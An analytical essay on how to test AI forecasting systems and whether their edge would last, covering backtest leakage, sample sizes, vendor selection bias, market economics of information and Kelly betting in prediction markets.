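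Mistakes in recording outcomes can decide a close contest. Suppose a system gives an event a 99.9% chance and its rival gives it 95%. The event happens, but the organiser records that it didn't. Under Metaculus's head-to-head formula, the system loses 391 points on that question, which lowers its average over 99 questions by about four points. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5% when an automated system decides the outcomes. Metaculus cancelled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. Whoever records outcomes or cancels questions shouldn't know which side would benefit.

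### Leakage in tests on past events

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so vendors often test their systems on events that have already happened. In such a backtest, the system has to forecast using only information available at some earlier date. If it has learned the outcome, or anything else from after that date, the test has a leak.

The model may have picked up the outcome in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for their training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may still have learned about later events. GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023, answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date and place. They admit that this could have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Telling a model to ignore later events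 doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent to use.

A common check is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, and to suspect leakage if it did better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale relative to a human crowd. Models know most about the period around their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes outdated. A model that does equally well before and after its cutoff may still be affected by leakage.

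Even partial leakage has a large effect. Suppose a model would forecast 40% without leakage and the event happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If partly remembered news of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which removes three-quarters of the penalty. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the penalty.

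Zhang and Stadie measured the effect of leaked outcomes by training two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated how the events turned out. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. By comparison, the largest lead over Kalshi and Polymarket prices that Gu and colleagues found was 0.0076, so one leaked article per question could produce an apparent edge as large as the best real ones.

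An auditor can still learn something from a backtest by looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, or by comparing the model with a similar one with a different cutoff. Zhang and Stadie used the first method and found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5, which scored 0.078 better just before its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant drop for GPT-5.4, although their tests could easily have missed a small one.

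Leakage can make a trading strategy look much better than it is. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models that know about later events with versions that don't. Knowing about later events raised one model's backtested return from 5.9 to 9.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and another's from 28.3 to 33.0, though a third family of models showed no gain. Testing only on events after the model's training cutoff removes this bias, but *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that this leaves a short test period and therefore little statistical power.

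Search is the second way later information can get into a test. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages related to 393 settled Metaculus questions, limiting the results to pages dated before each question opened (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*). For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some sites had updated old pages without changing the date. A 2016 article, for example, had a sidebar about a December 2023 missile launch, which answered a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile before 2024.

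When El Lahib and colleagues gave a model only clean pages, it had a Brier score of 0.242, hardly better than always saying 50%. Given only pages with serious leaks, it scored 0.108. This difference is close to a worst case, because they used only questions for which the search had found the answer, and a real system would read the leaked pages among many clean ones.

Search results can leak information about later events even when every page is correctly dated, because search engines rank old pages using what people have since found important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently.

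A careful vendor can reduce the problem. Alur and colleagues used a language model to look for leaks in the AIA Forecaster's search results, which came partly from their own collection of news. Few of the results leaked, and when they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five suspicious results, the score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. They call this the worst case, but their leak detector missed nine of the 25 leaks people found in a sample of 502, so the true effect could be somewhat larger, though probably still small.

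Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, checked more directly. For 130 questions she collected the news on the day each question opened, and for another 334 she collected it afterwards with a date filter. The models did about equally well on both sets, but scores vary so much between questions that a difference in score of less than about 0.04 would probably have looked like chance. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of the web saved before the outcomes. FutureSearch has built such a test, but it ranks the saved pages with a live Google search, so some hindsight may remain.

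Questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest in 2025 includes only settled questions, and she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer has to be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. If such questions make up 10% of a dataset, and a system that would normally score 0.15 on them deduces every answer this way, its overall score improves by 0.015.

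Questions written from old news are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions and gave it no news. It got over 80% of the yes/no answers right, compared with 50% for guessing. On ordinary Metaculus questions it got only 55% right. Paleka and colleagues don't show that any published system exploited these flaws, but a buyer can avoid them by testing on events that haven't happened yet.

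### How many questions it takes

The spring 2026 Metaculus result shows how large a test has to be. Over 99 questions, the bot team trailed the Pros by an average of 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.62 points. That implies a standard error of about 1.82 points. Multiplying this by the square root of 99 gives the standard deviation of the gap on individual questions, about 18 points, or nearly 15 times the average gap.

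The number of questions needed is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × spread ÷ gap)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a gap where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The last column below assumes 99 shared questions a season, as in spring, and three seasons a year.

| True gap, points per question | Questions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 99 | One season |
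| 1.25 (the gap in spring) | About 1,650 | Five and a half years |
| 0.26 (the gap in summer) | About 38,000 | Nearly 130 years |

A gap of 5.1 points is large. A forecaster would lose that much by saying 54% whenever the Pros correctly said 70%. Small gaps are much harder to detect because, by the formula, halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed.

The spread also has to come from recent data. In the second quarter of 2025, when the bots were much further behind, Metaculus reported an interval of plus or minus 8.61 points on 93 questions, which implies a spread of about 42 points. At that spread, detecting a gap of 1.25 points would have taken about 8,800 questions.

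An edge that is worth money can be easier to detect. In the earlier worked example, the price was 0.60, the AI forecast was 0.68 and the true chance was 0.70. If every question looked like that one, about 460 questions would be enough to detect the edge. But a real system won't have an equally large edge on every question, and tests often use far fewer questions. Lu cites a simulation of 50-question tournaments in which a noisy forecaster beat a perfect one 24% of the time. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* finds that even 100 questions can be too few.

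These figures all assume that the questions are independent. If the questions come in groups of five about the same event, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in a group, each one provides less than half as much information, and a test that needed 1,650 questions would need about 3,600. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason, although the top ten bots in spring would have been the same without the weights.

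A weak correlation among all the questions in a test does even more damage. If the gaps between the two sides' scores have a correlation of r for every pair of questions, then n questions are worth only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 1,650 questions are worth 94, and no number of questions can be worth more than 100. An election or a financial crisis could easily create a correlation that strong. A shock that affects both sides' scores equally does no harm because it leaves the gaps unchanged. But if a surprise election result favours one side's forecasts on trade, migration and interest rates, adding more questions from the same months won't solve the problem.

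### Picking the best of many entrants

A buyer who tests several vendors will tend to pick one that was lucky. Suppose 20 vendors, all exactly as good as the Pros, enter a contest like the spring one. If their luck is independent, the best will finish about 3.4 points ahead of the Pros on average, and it can truthfully advertise that it beat them. A single vendor can get a similar advantage by testing 20 versions of its system and publishing the best result.

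Testing vendors over a second period removes most of those that passed the first by luck. Suppose 100 vendors claim an edge but only five have one, and the test passes 5% of the vendors without an edge and 80% of those with one.

| | Vendors without an edge | Vendors with an edge |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 5 |
| Expected to pass once | 4.75 | 4 |
| Expected to pass twice | 0.24 | 3.2 |

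More than half of the vendors that win in one period have no edge, compared with about 7% of those that win in both periods. But requiring two wins means the buyer will reject nearly two of the five good vendors.

The buyer could instead demand stronger evidence from a single period, as Dominus did when testing 527 ForecastBench entries at once. With 20 entrants, the simplest correction for testing them all at once requires about 1.9 times as many questions, so it takes almost as much work as a second period. It also doesn't protect against luck that affects a whole period.

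Paleka and colleagues give an example of this kind of luck. A hidden coin toss sets the chance of heads on every later toss at two-thirds if it lands heads and one-third if it lands tails. An honest forecaster who hasn't seen the hidden coin says 50% each time. A second forecaster always says two-thirds and a third always says one-third. In a long contest, one of these two will almost certainly win and the other will come last, even though the honest forecaster has the best score on average. More tosses make this more certain. Only a new hidden coin can reveal the winner's luck, because the winner is then as likely to come last as first.

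In a real contest, the hidden coin might be the 2024 US presidential election. A system that forecast the politics of 2025 before the election as if it knew the winner would have looked very good or very bad, depending on whether it picked the right one. The second period needs new forecasting dates as well as new questions, so that the same election doesn't decide the results of both periods. Paleka and colleagues say it's unclear whether current AI systems make bets like this.

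Vendors will also want to update their systems between periods. Metaculus allows bot makers to do so even during a tournament. This is reasonable, since buyers want the current version, but the second result then tests the vendor's team more than any particular system. A buyer who wants to test the system itself should have the vendor run the old version alongside the new one.

### Tournaments, profits and client trials

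A buyer who can't wait for two periods has to rely on existing evidence. Tournament scores are the best existing evidence of accuracy, because outsiders choose the questions and keep the records, and everyone forecasts the same events. But those events may have little to do with the buyer's work. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflict. Most of those were about whether some type of incident would become more common in a particular country.

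Tournaments can also reward things other than accuracy. The winner of one 2022 contest said he had shaped his answers to maximise his chance of coming first. In Metaculus's tournaments, some bot makers found they could raise their scores on some numerical questions by putting all their probability on whole numbers. People entering forecasts by hand couldn't easily do the same, so Metaculus changed the format of those questions.

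Trading profits, unlike tournament results, show that someone could act on the forecasts at real prices. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, partly for the reasons discussed with Polymarket's biggest winners and partly because we mostly hear about the successes. For example, a founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. If he added no money and every bet was fair, he had at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that. His result would be strong evidence if someone had picked him in advance, but if 57,000 people had tried something similar, we might expect one to succeed by luck.

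South Park Commons, an investor in his company, Preseen, says he also won Metaculus's autumn tournament, and two of Preseen's bots finished in the top five the following spring. Luck is unlikely to explain all of these results together.

Returns on shares take even longer to judge. FutureSearch told Astral Codex Ten that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. Suppose the yearly return on such a portfolio typically varies by 20 percentage points. By the same formula, detecting a true advantage of 25 points a year would take five years, and detecting an advantage of five points would take 125 years.

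In a blind client trial, the client puts its own questions to the AI system and to its usual forecasters, and someone removes the names from the forecasts before anyone compares them. This is the only one of the three tests that directly measures how well the system does on the client's questions, including confidential ones. South Park Commons says Preseen has pilots under way at some of the world's largest hedge funds, a financial data company and a major asset manager, but it gives no results and doesn't say whether the pilots are blind.

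The main weakness of client trials is their small size. A ministry that can ask only 100 questions will reliably detect only a large gap in accuracy between the system and its analysts. It could still find out that the system isn't much worse, which may be enough at $8 a forecast. The ministry should also keep the forecasts away from decision-makers during the trial, because if it acts on a warning of unrest and prevents the unrest, the forecast will look wrong.

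Clients and vendors can also choose which trials to publicize. A vendor that runs ten pilots and publishes only the two that went well repeats the problem of picking the best of many entrants. The client can prevent this by agreeing with the vendor, before the first forecast, that either may publish the scores.

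## Whether an AI edge would last

A system that wins in two test periods had an edge during those periods. How long it keeps that edge depends largely on its rivals. Long before language models existed, economists had explained how competition erodes this kind of advantage.

### Why prices never reveal everything

If market prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, research would earn nothing and people would stop paying for it. Prices would then no longer reflect what research could uncover, and research would become profitable again. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), resolve this paradox with a model in which prices reveal only some of what informed traders know.

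In the model, an asset's return has two parts. Any trader can learn one part, θ, by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn the other in advance. Traders who don't pay can still watch the price, which rises when informed traders buy. But the price also moves for unrelated reasons, so they can't infer θ from it exactly. As more traders pay, the price reveals more about θ, and being informed becomes less valuable. Traders stop switching when the extra gains from being informed only just cover the cost.

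In the version that Grossman and Stiglitz solve, the share of the variation in θ that the price hides is

(e^(2ac) − 1) ÷ n

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the part they can learn divided by the variance of the part they can't. If 2ac is 0.2 and n is 1, the price fails to reflect about 22% of the variation. If the information costs a tenth as much, that share falls to 2%. The formula applies as long as some traders pay for the information and others don't.

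More unrelated trading makes research more profitable, but that attracts researchers until the price is as informative as before, which is why the amount of such trading isn't in the formula. By this reasoning, a wave of casual bettors would help an AI forecaster only until more AI forecasters arrived.

AI makes information much cheaper. Suppose human research on a market costs $2,000. Pricing mistakes worth less than that persist because nobody gains by correcting them. The first operator that can do the research for $8 can profit from these mistakes, and for a while it earns far more than it spends. Once rivals can also do it for $8, the mistakes that remain are worth about $8 plus trading costs and some payment for risk. That fits the account of the founder who made $2 million on Kalshi and didn't expect to repeat it.

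### Why skill can last when investors' gains don't

Investors may not be able to share in an edge by putting money into a fund, even if its manager is skilled. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) explains why. Investors judge a manager's skill from past returns and send money to funds they expect to do well. But a bigger fund moves prices more when it trades and has to spread its research more thinly, so each extra dollar earns less. Investors keep adding money until they expect to earn no more than they would from an index fund with the same risk.

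Suppose investors expect a manager to beat the index by 10% on the first dollar. Trading costs reduce that margin by one percentage point for every $100 million in the fund, and the manager charges a 1% fee. At $300 million, investors can expect to beat the index by 6%, so more money comes in. At $900 million, they can expect only to match it. The manager is as skilled as before and now collects $9 million a year in fees.

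Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles what happens when investment returns push a fund away from its best size, and proposes a different one. The warning for investors holds under either model: an AI fund's ordinary returns don't rule out an excellent forecaster, and even a fund with one may be a poor investment.

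In Berk and Green's model, the manager gets the reward because the manager's skill is scarce. An AI fund that rents the same model as everyone else may have nothing scarce. Even if it turns new investors away, other funds trading on similar forecasts will move prices just as new money would.

### How quickly forecasting ability spreads

Most AI forecasters run on models that anyone can rent, so rivals start with much of the same ability. Metaculus estimated that what a specialised system adds, such as research steps and corrections, improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In its autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots beat simple bots using the same model by 5 to 11 points a question. New models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equalled roughly six months to a year of model progress.

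That head start may be shrinking. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten estimated that ordinary chatbots were 9 to 12 months behind the best specialised systems, and by November Alexander put the gap at six months. Both figures are rough, and several people in the field had told him that Metaculus's estimate of nine months was too low.

Rivals can also download a model instead of renting one. These open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months.

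How far open models lag depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. None of these figures measures forecasting. The private benchmarks may be the better guide to forecasting, because developers can't train a model on outcomes that haven't happened yet either.

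Adding the two lags gives a rough upper limit on how long today's best system would stay ahead of the least sophisticated rival, someone using a downloaded model with a simple prompt. The limit is nine months if general models are six months behind specialised systems and open models are three months behind general ones, or 19 months if those lags are nine and ten months. A rival that builds its own specialised system would need less time to catch up, and hobbyists have built several of the best specialised systems.

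Rivals that use different models may still end up with similar forecasts. Ross, So and De Simone (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market of AI traders and found that more capable models behaved more alike, which made the market riskier when the traders had the same misinformation. Nobody has an edge if everyone has the same good forecast, but someone who spots a mistake that every model makes has a large one.

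### Trading on the news

The most direct evidence of an AI edge shrinking comes from the stock market. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether each of about 159,000 company headlines was good or bad for the share price. All the headlines appeared after the model's training data ended. A simulated strategy traded on overnight news at the next opening, buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news. It earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

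The table shows its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns vary, converted to a yearly figure.

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang think traders' use of language models may explain the decline, but call the evidence suggestive. Most of the biggest fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Ratios from short periods are also unreliable, with a standard error of about 2 for three months of data and 1.5 for five months. Because Lopez-Lira and Tang used one version of GPT-4 throughout, some of the decline may come from its knowledge going out of date.

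Other work shows declines too, though the reason is not always clear. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a news-trading strategy built by Didisheim and others. Its five-year Sharpe ratio fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, as language-reading models became widely available. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) reports that the trading signal from TimesFM, a model for forecasting data series, declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The signal did not change suddenly when either version of TimesFM came out, so the spread of that model is probably not the whole explanation.

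By 2026 there was little left to earn from reading news about large companies. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on S&P 500 shares from January to July, using news with company names removed and an analysis fixed in advance. The commercial models' readings had a correlation of about 0.075 with how shares moved between the previous close and the opening, but almost none with how they moved afterwards, because the opening price already reflected what the models extracted from the news. A model that the researchers had trained themselves had a correlation of 0.065 with the day's move in late 2025, but this fell to 0.020 in the 2026 test.

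This doesn't measure how much of Lopez-Lira and Tang's edge has gone, because they found it mainly in smaller companies. But agents that choose their own trades haven't done better with large ones. According to *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), an earlier benchmark, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), replayed headlines at the minute they came out and charged trading costs. No agent earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to ordinary market factors would explain.

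### What could preserve an edge

An operator can stay ahead for longer if it has something rivals can't rent, most obviously an unreleased model. Raschka's 93-day figure covers only public models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A lab that forecasts with a model for six months before releasing it has a lead over everyone who has to wait. But it gives up six months of income from customers, and another lab may release something as good first.

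A large computing budget seems to matter less for accuracy than for coverage. Averaging more than about five runs adds little accuracy, and in Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, the 15 most successful bot makers spent about $1.40 a question. But an operator that can afford to research hundreds of markets a week will find more mistakes than one that can afford ten.

Costly data can support a lasting edge in accuracy without much lasting profit. If a satellite feed costs $1 million a year, traders who would gain less than that won't buy it, so market prices won't fully reflect the feed's data. But by Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, if traders would gain more than that, more of them will buy the feed until the gain for each falls close to $1 million.

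A private record of past forecasts might also help a company keep its edge. With thousands of scored forecasts, it can see where its system is overconfident and train it on the outcomes. Rivals can do some of this with public questions, though, and a record of an old model's mistakes may not help much with the next model.

Skilled staff may be harder to copy. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that after ChatGPT's launch, hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 1.8 to 3.5% a year more than funds that didn't, after adjusting for risk. Smaller and younger hedge funds saw no significant gain. Although anyone could use ChatGPT, the researchers attribute the gains partly to the adopters' AI talent. The study covers too short a period to show whether the advantage lasts.

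US hedge funds that use AI to choose trades have a longer but less encouraging record. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) studied these funds, which for most of the period used older kinds of machine learning. NBER's summary of the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), reports that they beat other funds by about half a percentage point a month before 2017 and by roughly nothing afterwards. Early adopters lost their advantage too.

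Copying among the AI funds and new money don't easily explain the decline. The funds' returns had an average correlation of only 0.021 with one another, compared with 0.124 among similar funds without AI, so they weren't all making the same trades. Their share of hedge-fund assets didn't rise much until 2021, after they had lost their lead. Traders outside these funds may have found the same opportunities in other ways.

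### Fixed and rolling edges

A fixed edge comes from something an operator has today, such as a particular system or dataset, and it disappears once rivals have something as good. A rolling edge comes from reaching each new level of ability before rivals do, so an operator can keep it even if rivals copy everything it has now.

Closed models already have a lead over open ones, which their developers renew with new releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap "resets every release cycle", and the newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up".

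A forecaster's edge in accuracy can shrink even if its lead in months stays constant. Suppose the avoidable error in the leading forecaster's Brier score starts at 0.02 and halves every year, and a rival is always six months behind. The gap between their scores then also halves every year.

| Years from now | Leader's avoidable error | Rival's avoidable error | Leader's edge | Edge if the leader stops improving today |
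|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0283 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0141 | 0.0041 | −0.0059 |
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0021 | −0.0129 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 | 0.0010 | −0.0165 |

If the leader stops improving, the rival catches up after six months. If it keeps improving, it stays six months ahead, but its edge still halves every year because there is less error left to remove. The leader must also pay for each new generation of its system, and the reward may eventually fall to about that cost. An investor therefore needs to know both how many months ahead an operator is and how much room for improvement is left.

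### Is the best human level close to the limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI can far surpass people at chess because human limitations matter a great deal there, but that few real-world tasks are like this. In many other tasks, including forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests, they think people are already near the limit, because most of the remaining error is "irreducible" when events are partly random.

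Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but in July 2026 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He treats it as a test of how far AI will go in other skills. If AI forecasting reaches the top human level and stops there, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for now. If it keeps improving, he thinks we should expect the same in other skills. On the trend at the time, bots would be well past the best people by mid-2027, and he expected a decisive answer by mid-2028.

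Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have revised the prediction. In June 2026 their website, *AI as Normal Technology*, described its subject as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". That description is compatible with rapid progress up to the human level.

The weak point in this argument is that error is irreducible only for a given body of information. Suppose English-language news supports a 60% chance that a ruling party will keep its majority. Reading local reports would raise this to 80% half the time and lower it to 40% the other half. The best possible expected Brier score is 0.24 with the English news alone but 0.20 with the local reports as well. If human teams rarely have time to read the local reports, the extra 0.04 looks irreducible to them, but an AI that reads the reports could eliminate it.

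De Neufville, who works with Preseen, doubted in 2025 that language models were suited to forecasting because they didn't seem good at producing new insights. He changed his mind once they were solving important open problems in mathematics. He still thinks their judgement is generally worse than people's, but he now sees judgement as a less important part of forecasting. People often use it only because a full analysis would take too long, and AI can do the full analysis. He also points out that some of AI's flaws, such as failing to open certain web pages, should be easy to fix, which suggests that it isn't near its own limit.

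Still, nobody can learn by reading what a president will decide next month if the president hasn't decided yet. Human teams also have less avoidable error than their members do, because averaging their forecasts reduces noise. If most of the uncertainty comes from decisions and accidents that haven't happened yet, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right even though AI reads far more than people do.

The contests between bots and Pros so far fit either view. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the bots closed the gap by about 19 points, or roughly two points a month, but they gained only one more point by summer. This slowdown could be the start of a plateau at the human level. But Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the last change, which implies a 95% interval of about −6 to +8 points. The bots may therefore have got worse or, at the top of that range, roughly kept up their earlier pace.

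To prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong, AI would have to clearly beat a team of trained people on new geopolitical questions over several seasons. A lead on share prices wouldn't count. The people should be free to discuss the questions, update their forecasts and use simple tools, but not to consult an AI forecaster, since the AI would then partly be competing with itself. Both sides should agree beforehand on how large a lead would count as "meaningfully" better. If a third of Metaculus's 99 shared questions each season were geopolitical, it would take a year to detect a gap of about five points. Detecting a gap half that size would take four years, which is longer than Alexander expects to wait.

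Their view would gain support if newer AI systems stopped beating older ones on these questions once they reached about the level of the best human teams. Li and colleagues found that newer Claude models forecast Polymarket events no better than older ones. This apparent plateau can't show what a full system could do, because those models couldn't search.

Metaculus could also compare the forecasts it already has from the Pros and the bots. If both teams were close to the limit, they would give nearly the same probabilities. Averaging the forecasts of two equally accurate teams improves the Brier score by a quarter of the average squared difference between them, by the same formula as for blending an AI forecast with a market price. If the forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, averaging improves the score by 0.0025, so each team must have at least that much avoidable error.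 This would show that the human team could improve, but not that AI could outperform it.

### What the human record can and can't predict

The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project mostly stayed ahead from one year to the next, with a correlation of about 0.65 between years. Their skill was hard to copy, and they competed with other people, whose ability changed slowly. An AI forecaster's rivals can rent the same model and switch to a better one a few months later, so an investor can't use the human correlation to estimate how long an AI edge will last.

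An AI system that is no longer updated might keep its forecasting ability more reliably than a person does, though its knowledge would become outdated, and it could still lose its lead. Human forecasters' past results are more useful for judging the effect of luck, since the winners of one season, whether people or AI systems, will probably fall back towards the average in the next.

The record may also apply better to the makers of AI forecasters than to the systems themselves, because makers can carry over what they have learned about research, testing and correcting mistakes when they switch to a new model. If that know-how keeps some makers ahead, they should stay near the top through several model releases, even as their rivals get the same models. That would be much better evidence of a rolling edge than a large lead by a single bot, but there haven't been enough seasons to tell whether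 it happens.

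## What a lasting edge would earn in markets, and for whom

A trader with a lasting edge can reinvest her winnings, so a small advantage repeated many times could in principle turn a little money into a fortune. How much she makes depends on how much she stakes, how much the market can absorb and whether anyone keeps betting against her.

### How fast an edge can compound

In the earlier worked example, an event has a true chance of 0.70 and a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents. A trader who knows the true chance expects to gain a sixth of her stake. But if she stakes all her money each time, her first loss ruins her, and she has a 3% chance of surviving ten bets. If she stakes 1% each time, she is safe, but her money grows slowly.

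John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a solution in 1956. To make her capital grow as fast as possible in the long run, she should stake this fraction of it:

(p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here p is the true chance and c is the price, so she stakes 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 25%. If she starts with $100, she spends $25 on contracts. She ends up with $116.67 if the event happens and $75 if it doesn't. Her growth per bet is the average of the natural logarithms of these two multiples:

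0.7 × ln(1.1667) + 0.3 × ln(0.75) = 0.0216

Over 100 independent bets, one after another, that adds up to 2.16. On the typical path, where she wins 70 of them, she therefore multiplies her capital by e^2.16, or about 8.7. The average multiple is much higher, about 59, because a few very lucky runs pull it up. She also has about a one-in-six chance of finishing with less than she started with. Staking half as much each time would cut the typical multiple to 4.9, but also the chance of a loss to about one in 20.

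Rivals can slow this growth sharply without removing the edge altogether.

| Price after rivals trade | Kelly stake | Growth per bet | Typical multiple after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.0216 | 8.7 |
| 0.65 | 14% | 0.0056 | 1.8 |
| 0.69 | 3% | 0.0002 | 1.02 |

Moving the price from 0.60 to 0.65 halves the gap between the price and the true chance but cuts growth by about three-quarters, because the trader earns less on each dollar and should also stake fewer dollars.

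Nobody knows the true chance, so a trader must use her own forecast, q. If she bets by Kelly's formula at a market price of c, her capital is multiplied by q ÷ c if the event happens and by (1 − q) ÷ (1 − c) if it doesn't. Metaculus uses the same ratios in its head-to-head score, so an average lead of 2.16 points over the market price would correspond to growth of 0.0216 per bet.

Overconfidence is expensive under this rule. If the trader thinks the chance is 0.80 when it is really 0.70, she stakes half her capital on each bet. Every bet has a positive expected profit, but after 100 of them she typically has about half her money left. A forecaster less accurate than the price can sometimes profit from small, fixed bets, but would lose money with the same errors under Kelly betting. An investor therefore needs to know how a fund sets its stakes as well as how it makes its forecasts.

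### Fees, timing and bets that fail together

Fees take a large share of the growth. Under Kalshi's old fee formula, a 60-cent contract cost about 61.7 cents with the fee, which cuts the typical growth multiple from 8.7 to 4.5. If rivals have already moved the price to 65 cents, the fee cuts the multiple from 1.8 to 1.3.

The 8.7 also assumes that each bet settles before the next one starts. Prediction markets generally make traders pay in full upfront, so the money stays tied up until the contract settles or the trader sells. If she spread her capital equally over 100 independent bets at the same time, she would expect to gain about 17%. She needs many successive rounds of betting to reach 8.7, so markets that settle in hours or days suit her better than questions about next year's election.

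Bets on related events are riskier. If she stakes 25% on each of four contracts that all depend on the same party winning an election, she has staked everything on one result and has a 30% chance of losing it all. Under the Kelly rule, she would stake 25% on the four combined. An AI system can easily make this mistake if it researches each question separately without checking which of its bets would fail together.

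### Why $35 became $2 million but not $100 billion

Thin markets limit how much even an excellent forecaster can earn. Suppose every 1,000 contracts bought raise the price by one cent, and everyone pays the final price. A trader who knows that a contract priced at 60 cents is worth 70 cents does best by buying 5,000, which raises the price to 65 cents. She pays $3,250 and expects to make $250. Having more capital wouldn't increase her expected profit, because buying more contracts would push the price too high. If she bought 10,000, the price would reach 70 cents and she would expect to make nothing.

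This helps to explain the claim by Preseen's founder that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is arithmetically possible. At the growth rate in the example, it would take about 500 bets in a row, or between two and three a day. Once his stakes became too large for the markets, he would have needed more markets rather than more capital. Making $2 million at $250 per market takes 8,000 markets, or about 260 a week. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, but Astral Codex Ten says a person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to model it, and can then put in only a few thousand dollars.

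The founder told Alexander that he couldn't do it again because there was too little easy money left. Multiplying $2 million by the same factor would give about $114 billion. No forecaster could win that much in a year on the prediction markets, such as Kalshi, that are registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Total trading on those markets was just over $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (June 2026).

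Sports contracts make up more than 85% of Kalshi's volume, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026). A system whose edge is in politics or economics can therefore use that edge in only a small part of the market.

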